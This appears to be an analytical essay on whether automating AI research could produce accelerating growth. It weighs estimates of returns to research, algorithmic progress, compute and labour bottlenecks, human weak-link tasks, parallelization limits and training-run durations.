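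Davidson and colleagues find that automation activates two kinds of feedback. In the technological kind, progress in one research sector speeds up progress in another. For example, better algorithms help to design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. In the economic kind, higher output can pay for more research and more computers. Growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns.

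Mathematically, the test uses a table with one row and one column for each sector. Each entry is the percentage by which a 1 per cent improvement in the column's sector raises the technology of the row's sector after one round of research. Suppose there are only two sectors:

| | From a 1% improvement in software | From a 1% improvement in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves by | 0.5% | 0.4% |
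| Chips improve by | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Suppose software has just improved by 2 per cent and chips by 3 per cent. In the next round, software improves by 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 per cent, and chips by 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.3 per cent. Both gains are a tenth larger than in the previous round. Other starting combinations of gains settle into the same 2:3 ratio after a few rounds, and then also grow by a factor of 1.1 each round. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the table and the loop gain of the whole network. Growth accelerates by itself if the loop gain is above 1.

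In this example, each sector alone has a gain of only 0.5, so the network's higher gain comes from the connections between sectors. These connections have to run both ways to raise the gain. If better chips did nothing for software research, the network's gain would fall back to 0.5, however much AI helped to design chips.

The network's gain equals the sum of the returns when every technology enlarges the same pool of AI labour and that labour does all the research. If the returns in software and chip technology are both 0.6, a 1 per cent improvement in each enlarges the pool by 2 per cent. The extra labour then improves each technology by 1.2 per cent, so the gain is 1.2.

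#### The economy as part of the network

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* how AI changes the economic part of the network. An ordinary economy reinvests some of its output in machines, but doubling the machines without adding workers less than doubles output. If the elasticity of output with respect to machines is 0.4, doubling them raises output by 32 per cent. When AI can do 20 per cent of the workers' tasks, investment can also buy some of the labour. The elasticity of output with respect to machines and AI labour together is then 0.52, and doubling both raises output by 43 per cent. Explosive growth would still require better technology as well.

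In the paper's model, whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each area of technology, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. With historical estimates for the first two, the threshold is reached when AI does 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector. Automating 8 per cent would already double the economy's steady growth rate. Going from that doubling to unlimited acceleration takes only five more percentage points because the multiplier rises steeply near a loop gain of 1.

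Returns to research have historically diminished much less in hardware than in other sectors, so automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in the production of goods and services.

A threshold of 13 per cent is surprisingly low, as the paper acknowledges. The figure depends on how the model combines the work of people and machines. If AI does 13 per cent of the work in a process that uses only labour, doubling the amount of AI labour raises output by about 9 per cent. In the model, every further doubling adds another 9 per cent, even if the amount of human labour stays the same. In reality, the tasks that only people can do might limit overall progress, so each doubling would add less than the one before.

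History gives some reason to take this problem seriously. Machines have taken over far more than 13 per cent of the work that people did in 1800, yet growth has not exploded. The model's defenders could answer that those machines mostly replaced labour in farming and manufacturing and very little in research, where automation matters more. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important. They find that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but whether it will is an empirical question that can't be settled with the model.

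#### The six-year simulation

In the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years, calibrated to recent trends, AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of other tasks. Automating 5 per cent of tasks in every sector would fall far short of the model's threshold for a singularity, so the result depends on fully automating software research. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do, so six years is best read as the time it would take if almost nothing slowed progress. The paper describes the calibration as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope exercise.

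According to the paper, output may take many decades to become infinite when the combined feedback is only just above the threshold. A network that passes the threshold only because of its chip sector might also accelerate no faster than companies can adapt their factories.

Even if the software loop is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, research by AI could have much of its effect through older feedback loops. AI systems that do research could also help design chips, and the products they improve could earn money to buy more chips. The extra progress would show up as cheaper computation and higher investment, so a study of algorithms alone would not capture it.

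## Whether discoveries get harder faster than AI speeds them up

Whether the software loop can sustain acceleration depends mainly on the return to research. Eth and Davidson express this return in terms of the research needed for each doubling of efficiency. At the threshold, a return of 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. If the research needed triples each time, the return is about 0.63, and if it rises by only half, the return is about 1.7. Discoveries get harder in all three cases, so acceleration depends on how much harder they get.

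### Dividing one growth rate by another

Economists usually estimate the return on research effort by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, because nobody can measure the return directly. For an AI company, effort includes staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. They reason that a company spending its money well will buy each input until an extra dollar would bring the same progress whichever input it went to, so an input's share of spending reflects how much it matters.

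For example, suppose that staff accounts for a third of spending and grows 2.5-fold a year, while compute accounts for the rest and grows 3.3-fold. The continuous growth rates are the natural logarithms of these factors, 0.92 and 1.19. Their average, weighted by spending share, is (0.92 + 2 × 1.19) ÷ 3 = 1.10, so research effort triples each year. If efficiency also triples each year, the return to research is 1.10 ÷ 1.10 = 1. Cunningham and colleagues don't know the actual spending shares, so they assume that effort triples and get the same result.

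This calculation is valid only if efficiency grows at a steady rate, with extra effort offsetting the growing difficulty of the problems. If a laboratory stops hiring and buying chips, its researchers still make discoveries, so efficiency rises while effort stays constant. The ratio is then infinite, even though research has not become easier. If the laboratory instead increases its effort tenfold within a year, efficiency growth takes time to catch up, so the ratio is too low.

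AI may already be disturbing the balance. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If such growth makes AI a large part of research effort, the simple ratio will become an unreliable estimate of the return when people most want to know it.

### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence that discoveries get harder comes from other industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. In the industries, products and firms studied, research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. Doubling the number of components on a chip about every two years, known as Moore's law, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early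 1970s. *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), The Register's news report on an earlier version of the paper, puts the decline in semiconductor research productivity at 6.8 per cent a year.

These figures imply a high return, even though falling productivity sounds bad for the software loop. Doubling every two years is continuous growth of about 35 per cent a year. If productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year while chips kept improving at that pace, research effort must have grown by about 6.8 per cent a year, which gives a return of 35 ÷ 6.8, or about 5. Productivity in this sense falls whenever steady progress takes a growing number of researchers, whether the return is 5 or 0.5, so we can't tell from the decline alone which side of the threshold a field is on.

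The return for the whole American economy is much lower. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed the data that Bloom and colleagues used for 1948 to 2014. Total factor productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research input by 5.15 per cent, a ratio of 0.27. However, the software loop depends on algorithmic efficiency, and raising that by 1 per cent is a very different achievement from raising an economy's productivity by 1 per cent.

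Erdil and colleagues also doubt that the economy-wide data can support such an estimate. Research input and productivity rise together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations. A statistical test could not rule out that research input had no effect on productivity. Most estimates of this kind have a similar problem, because a ratio can be calculated for any two steadily growing quantities, whether or not one drives the other.

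### Estimates for software

The best software data in Erdil and colleagues' study are for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. A stronger version can match an older one with less computation, so they inferred its efficiency from its playing strength between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests run each day on the platform where developers try out changes.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and its testing by 23 per cent, so dividing the first by the second gives a return of 2.4. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to 255 observations and allowed for sudden jumps, they estimated a return of 0.83. If that estimate is right, testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can support long-run efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent. In that case, Stockfish's much faster growth was not steady, and the simple ratio was misleading.

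For four other fields, they knew only the average rate of progress, which they compared with growth in the number of people publishing on the subject. They started with a deliberately wide 90 per cent range for the return, from 0.03 to 37, and used the data to narrow it.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of the return | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
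| Image recognition and other computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Learning from trial and error (practice needed) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

All four central estimates exceed 1, but only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The chess estimate is below 1, but its standard error is 0.15, so the difference is not statistically significant.

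Fast progress did not mean a high return. Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solvers, but its simple ratio of 1.45 implies that its number of authors nearly doubled every year, compared with growth of about 9 per cent a year for SAT solvers. The vision estimate therefore depends on how one counts researchers in a very young field. Erdil and colleagues counted only authors who published on both vision and deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Counting everyone in computer vision would probably show slower growth in effort and a higher return. Including growth in the computing power those authors used would probably lower the return.

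Other models rely on these uncertain numbers. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses a default return of 1.25 for software and lets the underlying parameter vary by about a factor of ten.

Eth and Davidson use the same estimates but give most weight to computer vision, because it is closest to modern AI. They add a rough calculation for algorithms in general. Half of all algorithm families improved by more than 28 per cent a year on very large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, which suggests a return of about 4. They warn readers to treat this figure with great caution, which is fair, since most programmers don't work on better algorithms.

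Eth and Davidson then argue that the vision estimate leaves out two kinds of progress. Improvements made after a model's main training multiply the gains from better training, which might double the return. Better software also gives AI new abilities, which might double it again. Applied in full, these adjustments would give a return of almost 6, but their best guess is a more cautious 1 to 4. The adjustments are less well supported than the data they start from. They raise the growth of efficiency but not the growth of research effort, so they exaggerate the return if additional researchers produced the additional gains.

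### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates for language models depend heavily on which improvements count. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that had been tested on predicting the same sets of text. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and publication date. The effect of the date shows how much a model or its training set could shrink each year with no loss in performance.

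One study found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means efficiency rose roughly threefold each year. The 95 per cent range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The study covers only pretraining and ends before the first reasoning models.

Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) estimates that all software improvements combined, including better data, cut the training compute needed for a given capability several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. Cunningham and colleagues take tenfold as his estimate for the whole development process. Later training stages could account for much of the difference between that figure and the pretraining estimate. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements after pretraining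 were worth a threefold yearly increase in training compute, compared with 2.8-fold for better training algorithms. Multiplying the two gives 8.4-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. It considers models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less training compute than any earlier model. Their trend implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold each year. A copy of the post on the discussion forum LessWrong includes a debate about whether a few outliers drive the result. The author replies that at three capability levels without the suspect models, the gains are still 16- to 26-fold. The author also concedes that the data leave out proprietary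 models whose training compute nobody can estimate well, but expects this to make the result too low.

At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed. This estimate excludes some of the main ways developers save compute, such as using better data or training a smaller model on more text.

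The table shows the return to research that each estimate would imply if research effort tripled every year.

| Estimate | What improves | Gain per year | Implied return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training, with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | 0.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole development process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
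| Ho (2026) | Whole development process | About 10-fold | 2.1 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2.5–3.7 |

Depending on the estimate used, the software loop can therefore appear to die out, sit on the threshold or far exceed it. The result also depends on how fast research effort is assumed to grow. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. These totals include compute for serving customers, but if research effort also grew fourfold a year, the return would fall to 0.8 on the pretraining estimate and 1.7 on the tenfold estimate.

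The whole development process is the right thing to measure for the software loop, because an AI researcher can benefit from any part of it. But the tenfold estimate is less certain than the one for pretraining, because companies have published little about the compute behind models released after 2024. The return it implies also combines a recent rate of progress with a rough guess at how fast effort has grown.

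Catch-up progress is harder to interpret. A company that follows the leaders can learn from their publications and train on text their models wrote, so dividing its gains by the growth of its own effort would greatly overstate the return. Still, a company whose AI did all the research could make similar gains by using an existing model to train an equivalent one more cheaply. If the new model were also cheaper to run, the company could run more AI researchers. But it would have no equally capable model to train from when it tried to build one better than any that exists.

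Estimates of software progress are harder to interpret when they include gains from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge notes that two data-labelling companies, ScaleAI and SurgeAI, each have revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories. He finds it plausible that this spending grows three- to fourfold a year, like spending on compute. Adding it to research effort would hardly change how fast that effort grows, but a software loop without outside inputs would have to produce the data itself.

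### Easy gains first

The returns to research measured for human researchers may not apply to AI, because AI could quickly make the improvements it is good at and then get stuck. Cunningham and colleagues consider this one of the best arguments against acceleration, and say many people have observed it informally. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty modeled it mathematically in *An apple-picking model of AI R&D* (2026).

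An early burst of progress could be misleading. Suppose a training program has room for ten independent improvements of 10 per cent each, and an AI system can find six of them. It might find all six within a week, making the program about 1.8 times as efficient. After that it finds nothing, however many copies work on the problem, so the measured return would be very high in the first week and zero in the second. The loop continues only if the more efficient program produces a model that can find a seventh improvement.

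To distinguish this from lasting progress, experiments must compare AI's gains with the money spent on them. In July 2026, METR published a study by Cunningham, Shetty and two colleagues that proposes a measure of optimisation ability called the expenditure horizon and applies it to NanoGPT, a small program for training language models. Each attempt at this task is cheap and easy to score, which makes the task convenient for experiments but also favours AI. Continued gains there would therefore be only weak evidence about research that is expensive to check.

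The history of language models suggests that the expensive discoveries matter most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) measures how much individual innovations reduced the compute needed for training. At the scale of 2023 models, it attributes 72 per cent of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, which today's language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The paper concludes that long periods of small refinements separate rare large advances.

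If that pattern holds, an AI that is excellent at refinements but never finds the next transformer would miss most of the progress. As a rough guide, if 72 per cent of a threefold yearly gain came from such a change, everything else would give only about a 1.4-fold gain a year. With research effort tripling, the return would then be about 0.3. The 72 per cent share depends on the scale of the training run and on which innovations the researchers tested, so it may not apply to other kinds of progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, than with designing new architectures.

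Some of the work that takes few resources also has limited room for improvement. AI could at most double the speed of the chip-level programs in the earlier example. At the ordinary pace of threefold improvement a year, a doubling takes less than eight months. An AI could achieve it in a few days but could never repeat it.

### New sources of improvement

The main reply to this objection is that people keep finding new kinds of improvement before the old ones run out. Eth and Davidson give the example of work done after pretraining, when developers can train a model further for particular tasks, improve the instructions they give it or connect it to tools. A study they cite found that a single innovation of this kind often improves performance in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally as much as a 100-fold increase. These gains multiply those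 from better pretraining, so a slowdown in one area need not slow progress as a whole.

This can happen even in a mature field. In 2020, after years of mostly small improvements, Stockfish's developers added a lightweight neural network for judging positions, and the engine's efficiency jumped. Reasoning models similarly gave developers something new to improve after several years focused mostly on larger training runs.

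But in many fields, progress does nearly stop. According to an analysis that Eth and Davidson cite, close to half of all algorithm families saw almost no improvement over several decades, even on very large problems, while about a quarter doubled their efficiency in less than a year on average. Progress in linear programming, for example, slowed down. Ho and colleagues cite one study that found a more than 1,000-fold speedup from better algorithms between 1988 and 1995, and another that found only a ninefold speedup over roughly the first two decades of this century. The studies used different problems and programs, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is far too large to dismiss. The later study also found that algorithms could now solve many problems that had been out of reach, an improvement that speedups on older problems don't capture.

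There is therefore good evidence that new sources of improvement appear for AI as a whole, but poor evidence that they do for any single technique. This evidence also comes from a period when people made the discoveries, with more researchers and more computing power every year. AI research could keep avoiding diminishing returns in this way only if AI can also find new directions, and the historical returns cannot show whether it will. A company with a large AI workforce could at least explore many more directions at once, which might make up for weaker judgement about which are promising.

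## Whether compute, time or remaining human work would limit the loop

Ideas in AI research usually have to be tested before anyone knows whether they work, so exploring many directions at once takes chips as well as researchers. The return to research combines all inputs into a single quantity, research effort, which is assumed to grow along with AI labour. But a fixed stock of chips could limit effort, as could tasks that only people can do or experiments that take a long time however many researchers there are. Each extra AI researcher would then add less effort than the last, and the loop gain would fall even if discoveries got no harder to find.

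### Chips for experiments

AI companies already use most of their research compute for experiments and other preparation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute 9.6 per cent of this to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for trial runs of various sizes, machine-written training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The equivalent estimates are 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they went public.

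These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a higher share of the actual calculations because they keep chips busier than experiments do. The OpenAI figure also relies on investor documents that included a forecast for the last quarter, and on Epoch AI's assumption that the company had spread its research costs over two years. Still, the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of five for final runs to make up half.

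OpenAI therefore had little spare computing power. Cancelling every final training run would have given the rest of its research about 11 per cent more compute. Also diverting the $1.8 billion of compute that served customers would have raised the increase to about 50 per cent, but cut off the revenue they brought in. AI systems doing research would also have to run on some of the same chips.

Whether compute would hold back a much larger workforce depends on how well labour can replace compute, which compute's large share of spending doesn't measure. Economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which companies increase their compute per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. If they use 2 per cent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2 and the inputs are substitutes. If they use only 0.5 per cent more, it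 is 0.5 and the inputs are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

The table shows how much research effort grows if AI multiplies research labour while compute stays fixed, assuming labour and compute each account for half of spending at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
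|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| 0.71 | × 3.9 | × 5.6 | × 5.7 |
| 0.83 | × 6 | × 24 | × 32 |
| 1 | × 10 | × 1,000 | none |
| 2.58 | × 35 | × 320,000 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is below 1, adding AI researchers without more compute can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. Near that ceiling, discoveries keep getting harder while effort hardly grows, so progress slows. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates where the ceiling would be. It cites an elasticity estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would limit AI research to about six times its current pace. Other economic estimates imply ceilings from about 2 to 100 times the current pace.

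The ceilings also depend on the assumption that spending is split equally. If compute accounts for two thirds of spending, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32 to about 8.

#### Two conflicting estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they treated raw compute as the input to research, the elasticity was 2.58. When they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning trial runs close in size to the company's largest training runs, it was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would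 mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates conflict because calculations got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest training runs grow 100-fold, a near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute and a shrinking share on staff. If they were buying calculations, they were substituting compute for researchers as compute became cheaper. But if they were buying near-frontier experiments, they were paying more and more for something researchers could not replace.

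Neither estimate is solid, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. That ratio is uncertain, since Denain and Wu give a much larger share for everything except final runs. The estimates would not change if the true ratio were constant at a different level, but they would if it had changed over time. The experiment version is especially vulnerable because a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

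The higher estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When they used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, while the lower estimate stayed near zero. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in all their checks, but this change crosses 1, the value below which there is a ceiling. The 0.89 estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so it is also compatible with 1. In a separate article, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on less reliable data and assumptions than most people realise, and call for experiments.

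#### More from each experiment

Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1 and the number of experiments is fixed, the software loop can accelerate by itself only if a fixed number of human researchers would already be enough to produce accelerating progress without AI, which is implausible.

Forethought replies that a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. Whether the loop accelerates again depends on the return to research.

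This works only if experiments on models of a given capability stay useful. Better algorithms also make the largest models more capable, and if experiments have to match that capability, the same chips can run no more experiments than before. Forethought answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. If such experiments were irreplaceable, hiring more researchers could not have prevented a slowdown. This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck, though the few companies responsible for most of the progress may have increased their compute fast enough to avoid the shortage.

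Better researchers can also learn more from each experiment by choosing more promising ideas, finding mistakes before a run starts, stopping failing runs early and drawing conclusions from smaller models. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they address the effect of better workers, which the manufacturing estimates leave out because they are based on the number of workers, not on how smart or fast they are.

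Another weakness of the manufacturing estimates is that they typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while AI might raise the ratio of labour to compute many thousandfold. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies reorganise their work to suit their new mix of inputs. AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.

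Forethought considers an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1 most likely. At the lower end, 100 times the labour would yield 6 times the effort, compared with 10 times at the upper end. A million times the labour would yield 24 times the effort, compared with 1,000 times. Limited compute would therefore slow the loop somewhat at first and a great deal later. Taking this into account, Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that AI could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year without more hardware. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold a year, the same increase takes a little over four years.

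Davidson and Houlden give a probability of about 60 per cent that a software intelligence explosion would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress in under a year, and only about 20 per cent that it would produce more than ten years' worth in that time. Tom Davidson also wrote the Forethought note, so these are not independent opinions. But he is a leading critic of the compute objection, and even he expects the loop to have limited reach.

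In all of these arguments, the number of chips is fixed. This helps isolate the software loop, but the number is unlikely to stay fixed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If nothing can substitute for experiments, research can still speed up as fast as companies add chips. The software loop would then be only as fast as the money loop, so automating research would not make the feedback much stronger than it already is.

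### Methods that need large training runs

A shortage of training compute could also make the discoveries less valuable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traces most of the measured gains since 2012 to methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Its experiments compared LSTMs and transformers with at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target in predicting text, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the two trends gives a 77-fold saving at 2017 compute levels.

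At 2023 levels of compute, the improvements that the study could account for add up to a 3,360-fold saving. Changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 88 per cent of that saving, measured logarithmically. For training runs as small as those in the experiments, the total gain over ten years might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law gives over the same period.

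Part of what looks like steady discovery may therefore come from larger training runs. The study illustrates this with a model design called a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Suppose nobody invents anything new and companies only train ever larger models of this design. Efficiency measured against an LSTM would still grow by about 63 per cent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as runs get larger. It would not grow when measured against an ordinary transformer, because the design saves about half the compute at every scale.

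If compute stopped growing, companies would keep their existing savings, but those savings would stop increasing. A discovery as important as the transformer would still be worth its full value at the current scale. Between such discoveries, companies would have to rely on refinements that help equally at every scale, and those in the study together gave less than a tenfold gain between 2012 and 2023. Growing compute helped produce the historical return to research, so that return could overstate what a loop running on fixed chips would achieve.

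The study's estimates are less certain than the direction of the effect. It extrapolates trends from tiny models across several orders of magnitude, so small errors in the slopes can greatly change the results. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so the study may exaggerate the transformer's advantage. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out later advances, including reasoning models. It cites an estimate that reasoning models are equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

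As with the knowledge loop, the main reply is that researchers may have focused on large runs because compute was growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if chips became scarce, AI researchers could look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university groups with small budgets already do. This is plausible, but there is little historical evidence of how productive such a search would be, because the companies with the most resources have hardly needed to try it.

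There is also disagreement about how much compute it takes to recognise a good method. Josephson argues that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale are the ones that need the most compute to find and validate. If so, a fixed stock of chips would limit the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. However, the transformer's inventors tested it with roughly a ten-millionth of the compute of the largest training runs in 2025. Similarly, the experiments with LSTMs revealed the transformer's growing advantage in models that take little compute to train. AI researchers could probably use many small runs to identify methods with promising trends, and save large runs for checking whether the trends continue.

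### Work that only people can do

Even with plenty of chips, AI might be unable to do part of the research. People may still have to choose which questions matter, judge ambiguous results or approve expensive runs. If that work is essential, it eventually limits how fast research can go. Aghion, Jones and Jones argued in 2017 that growth in whole economies is limited in the same way, by tasks that are essential but hard to improve, however fast everything else gets better. Economists call such tasks weak links. Charles Jones returned to the argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

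Suppose an algorithmic improvement takes 100 hours of research, and AI can do 90 of them. Even if AI's part becomes free and instant, people must still do the other 10 hours, so the same staff can make at most ten times as many improvements. The loop weakens well before research reaches that limit. The last column of the table shows the loop gain, assuming that the return to research is 1.5 and that a 1 per cent increase in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 1 per cent faster at its part.

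| AI's speed at its part | Hours per improvement | Overall speedup | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 100 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 4.5 times faster | 30 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| 10 times faster | 19 | 5.3 | 0.71 |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 | 9.2 | 0.12 |
| Free and instant | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At first, AI's part of the work takes 90 per cent of the time, so making AI faster helps almost as much as it would if AI did all the work. By the time AI is ten times faster, its part takes 9 of 19 hours, so further speed helps much less. The loop stops sustaining its own acceleration after a 3.3-fold speedup, even though the return to research stays at 1.5.

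Cunningham and colleagues report METR's experiments on NanoGPT, a small program for training language models. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their returns then fell much faster than those from human labour, and performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Interviews with contributors suggested that each 1 per cent increase in speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence. It also describes agents from mid-2026, and later ones might keep finding improvements beyond the point where these stopped.

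The best reply to the weak-link argument is that the human share of the work is not fixed. If AI learns to do 9 of the remaining 10 hours of work, the limit rises from a tenfold to a 100-fold speedup, and if it learns to do everything, this limit disappears. Automating the last tenth of the work may therefore matter more than automating the first nine tenths. The loop could keep accelerating if each improvement in AI also let it take over more tasks, though the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

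Companies might also decide that some human work is not essential, and let AI approve routine experiments while people check only a sample of the results. This would remove a delay but could let more errors through, so fewer proposed improvements would make it into the next system. The weak-link argument is therefore strong when research is mostly automated and much weaker when it is fully automated. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually concern full automation, but research has to be partly automated first.

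### How many researchers can work at once

Some steps in research have to wait for others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would need to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

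Standard growth models set no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. In Jones's equation, crowding reduces the value of extra researchers, but each doubling of their number still speeds up progress by the same proportion. With a crowding exponent λ of 0.6, a workforce a million times larger would work about 4,000 times as fast. Trammell considers this implausible because, he argues, the tools available at any given time let only a finite number of researchers work usefully in parallel. He calls tools that raise this number "parallelization technology". An example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more compute at once.

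AI research has at least two bottlenecks that could limit the loop. Some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so extra chips can run more experiments at once but cannot shorten each one indefinitely. Researchers also have to coordinate by dividing up the work, avoiding duplication, learning from each other's results and combining what they find. Faster thinking would help with coordination but would not shorten a training run.

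In Trammell's model, whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly the usable workforce grows. Jones's equation gives a rough version of the result. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β, which measures how quickly discoveries get harder, is 0.4. If the usable workforce grows by at least 1 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency, parallelization never becomes the tighter limit, and the growth rate of efficiency rises by 15 per cent with each doubling of efficiency. If the workforce grows by only 0.8 per cent, the growth rate rises by about 6 per cent per doubling. If it grows by two thirds of 1 per cent, the growth rate stays constant, so efficiency grows exponentially. A return to research above 1 is therefore not enough by itself to ensure acceleration.

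Nobody knows which of these cases describes AI research, and Trammell says economists have barely studied the question. He thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up with the supply of researchers. That is only mildly reassuring, because the supply grew more slowly than automation would allow.

AI researchers should at least be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment records, so the number that can work together might jump sharply. The limit would then matter only after progress had sped up a great deal. Trammell adds that AI could speed up research without adding researchers, for example by developing better judgement. Copies of today's models tend to share the same biases, but companies might eventually train copies to be more varied than a human team.

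#### The length of a training run

Training the next model is the longest step in each round of the software loop, at least when an improvement requires a new model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days to train. At that pace, a company could complete only two to four rounds a year, however many AI researchers it had.

Forethought considers the time needed to train each generation and limited compute for experiments the two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, but it argues that better algorithms can gradually shorten training runs. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a company could train an equally capable model in ten days instead of 100. It could also train for the full 100 days and get a much better model, or divide the gain by cutting the run to about 32 days while using three times as much effective compute. Because shorter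 rounds bring smaller improvements, a company may not want to make them as short as possible.

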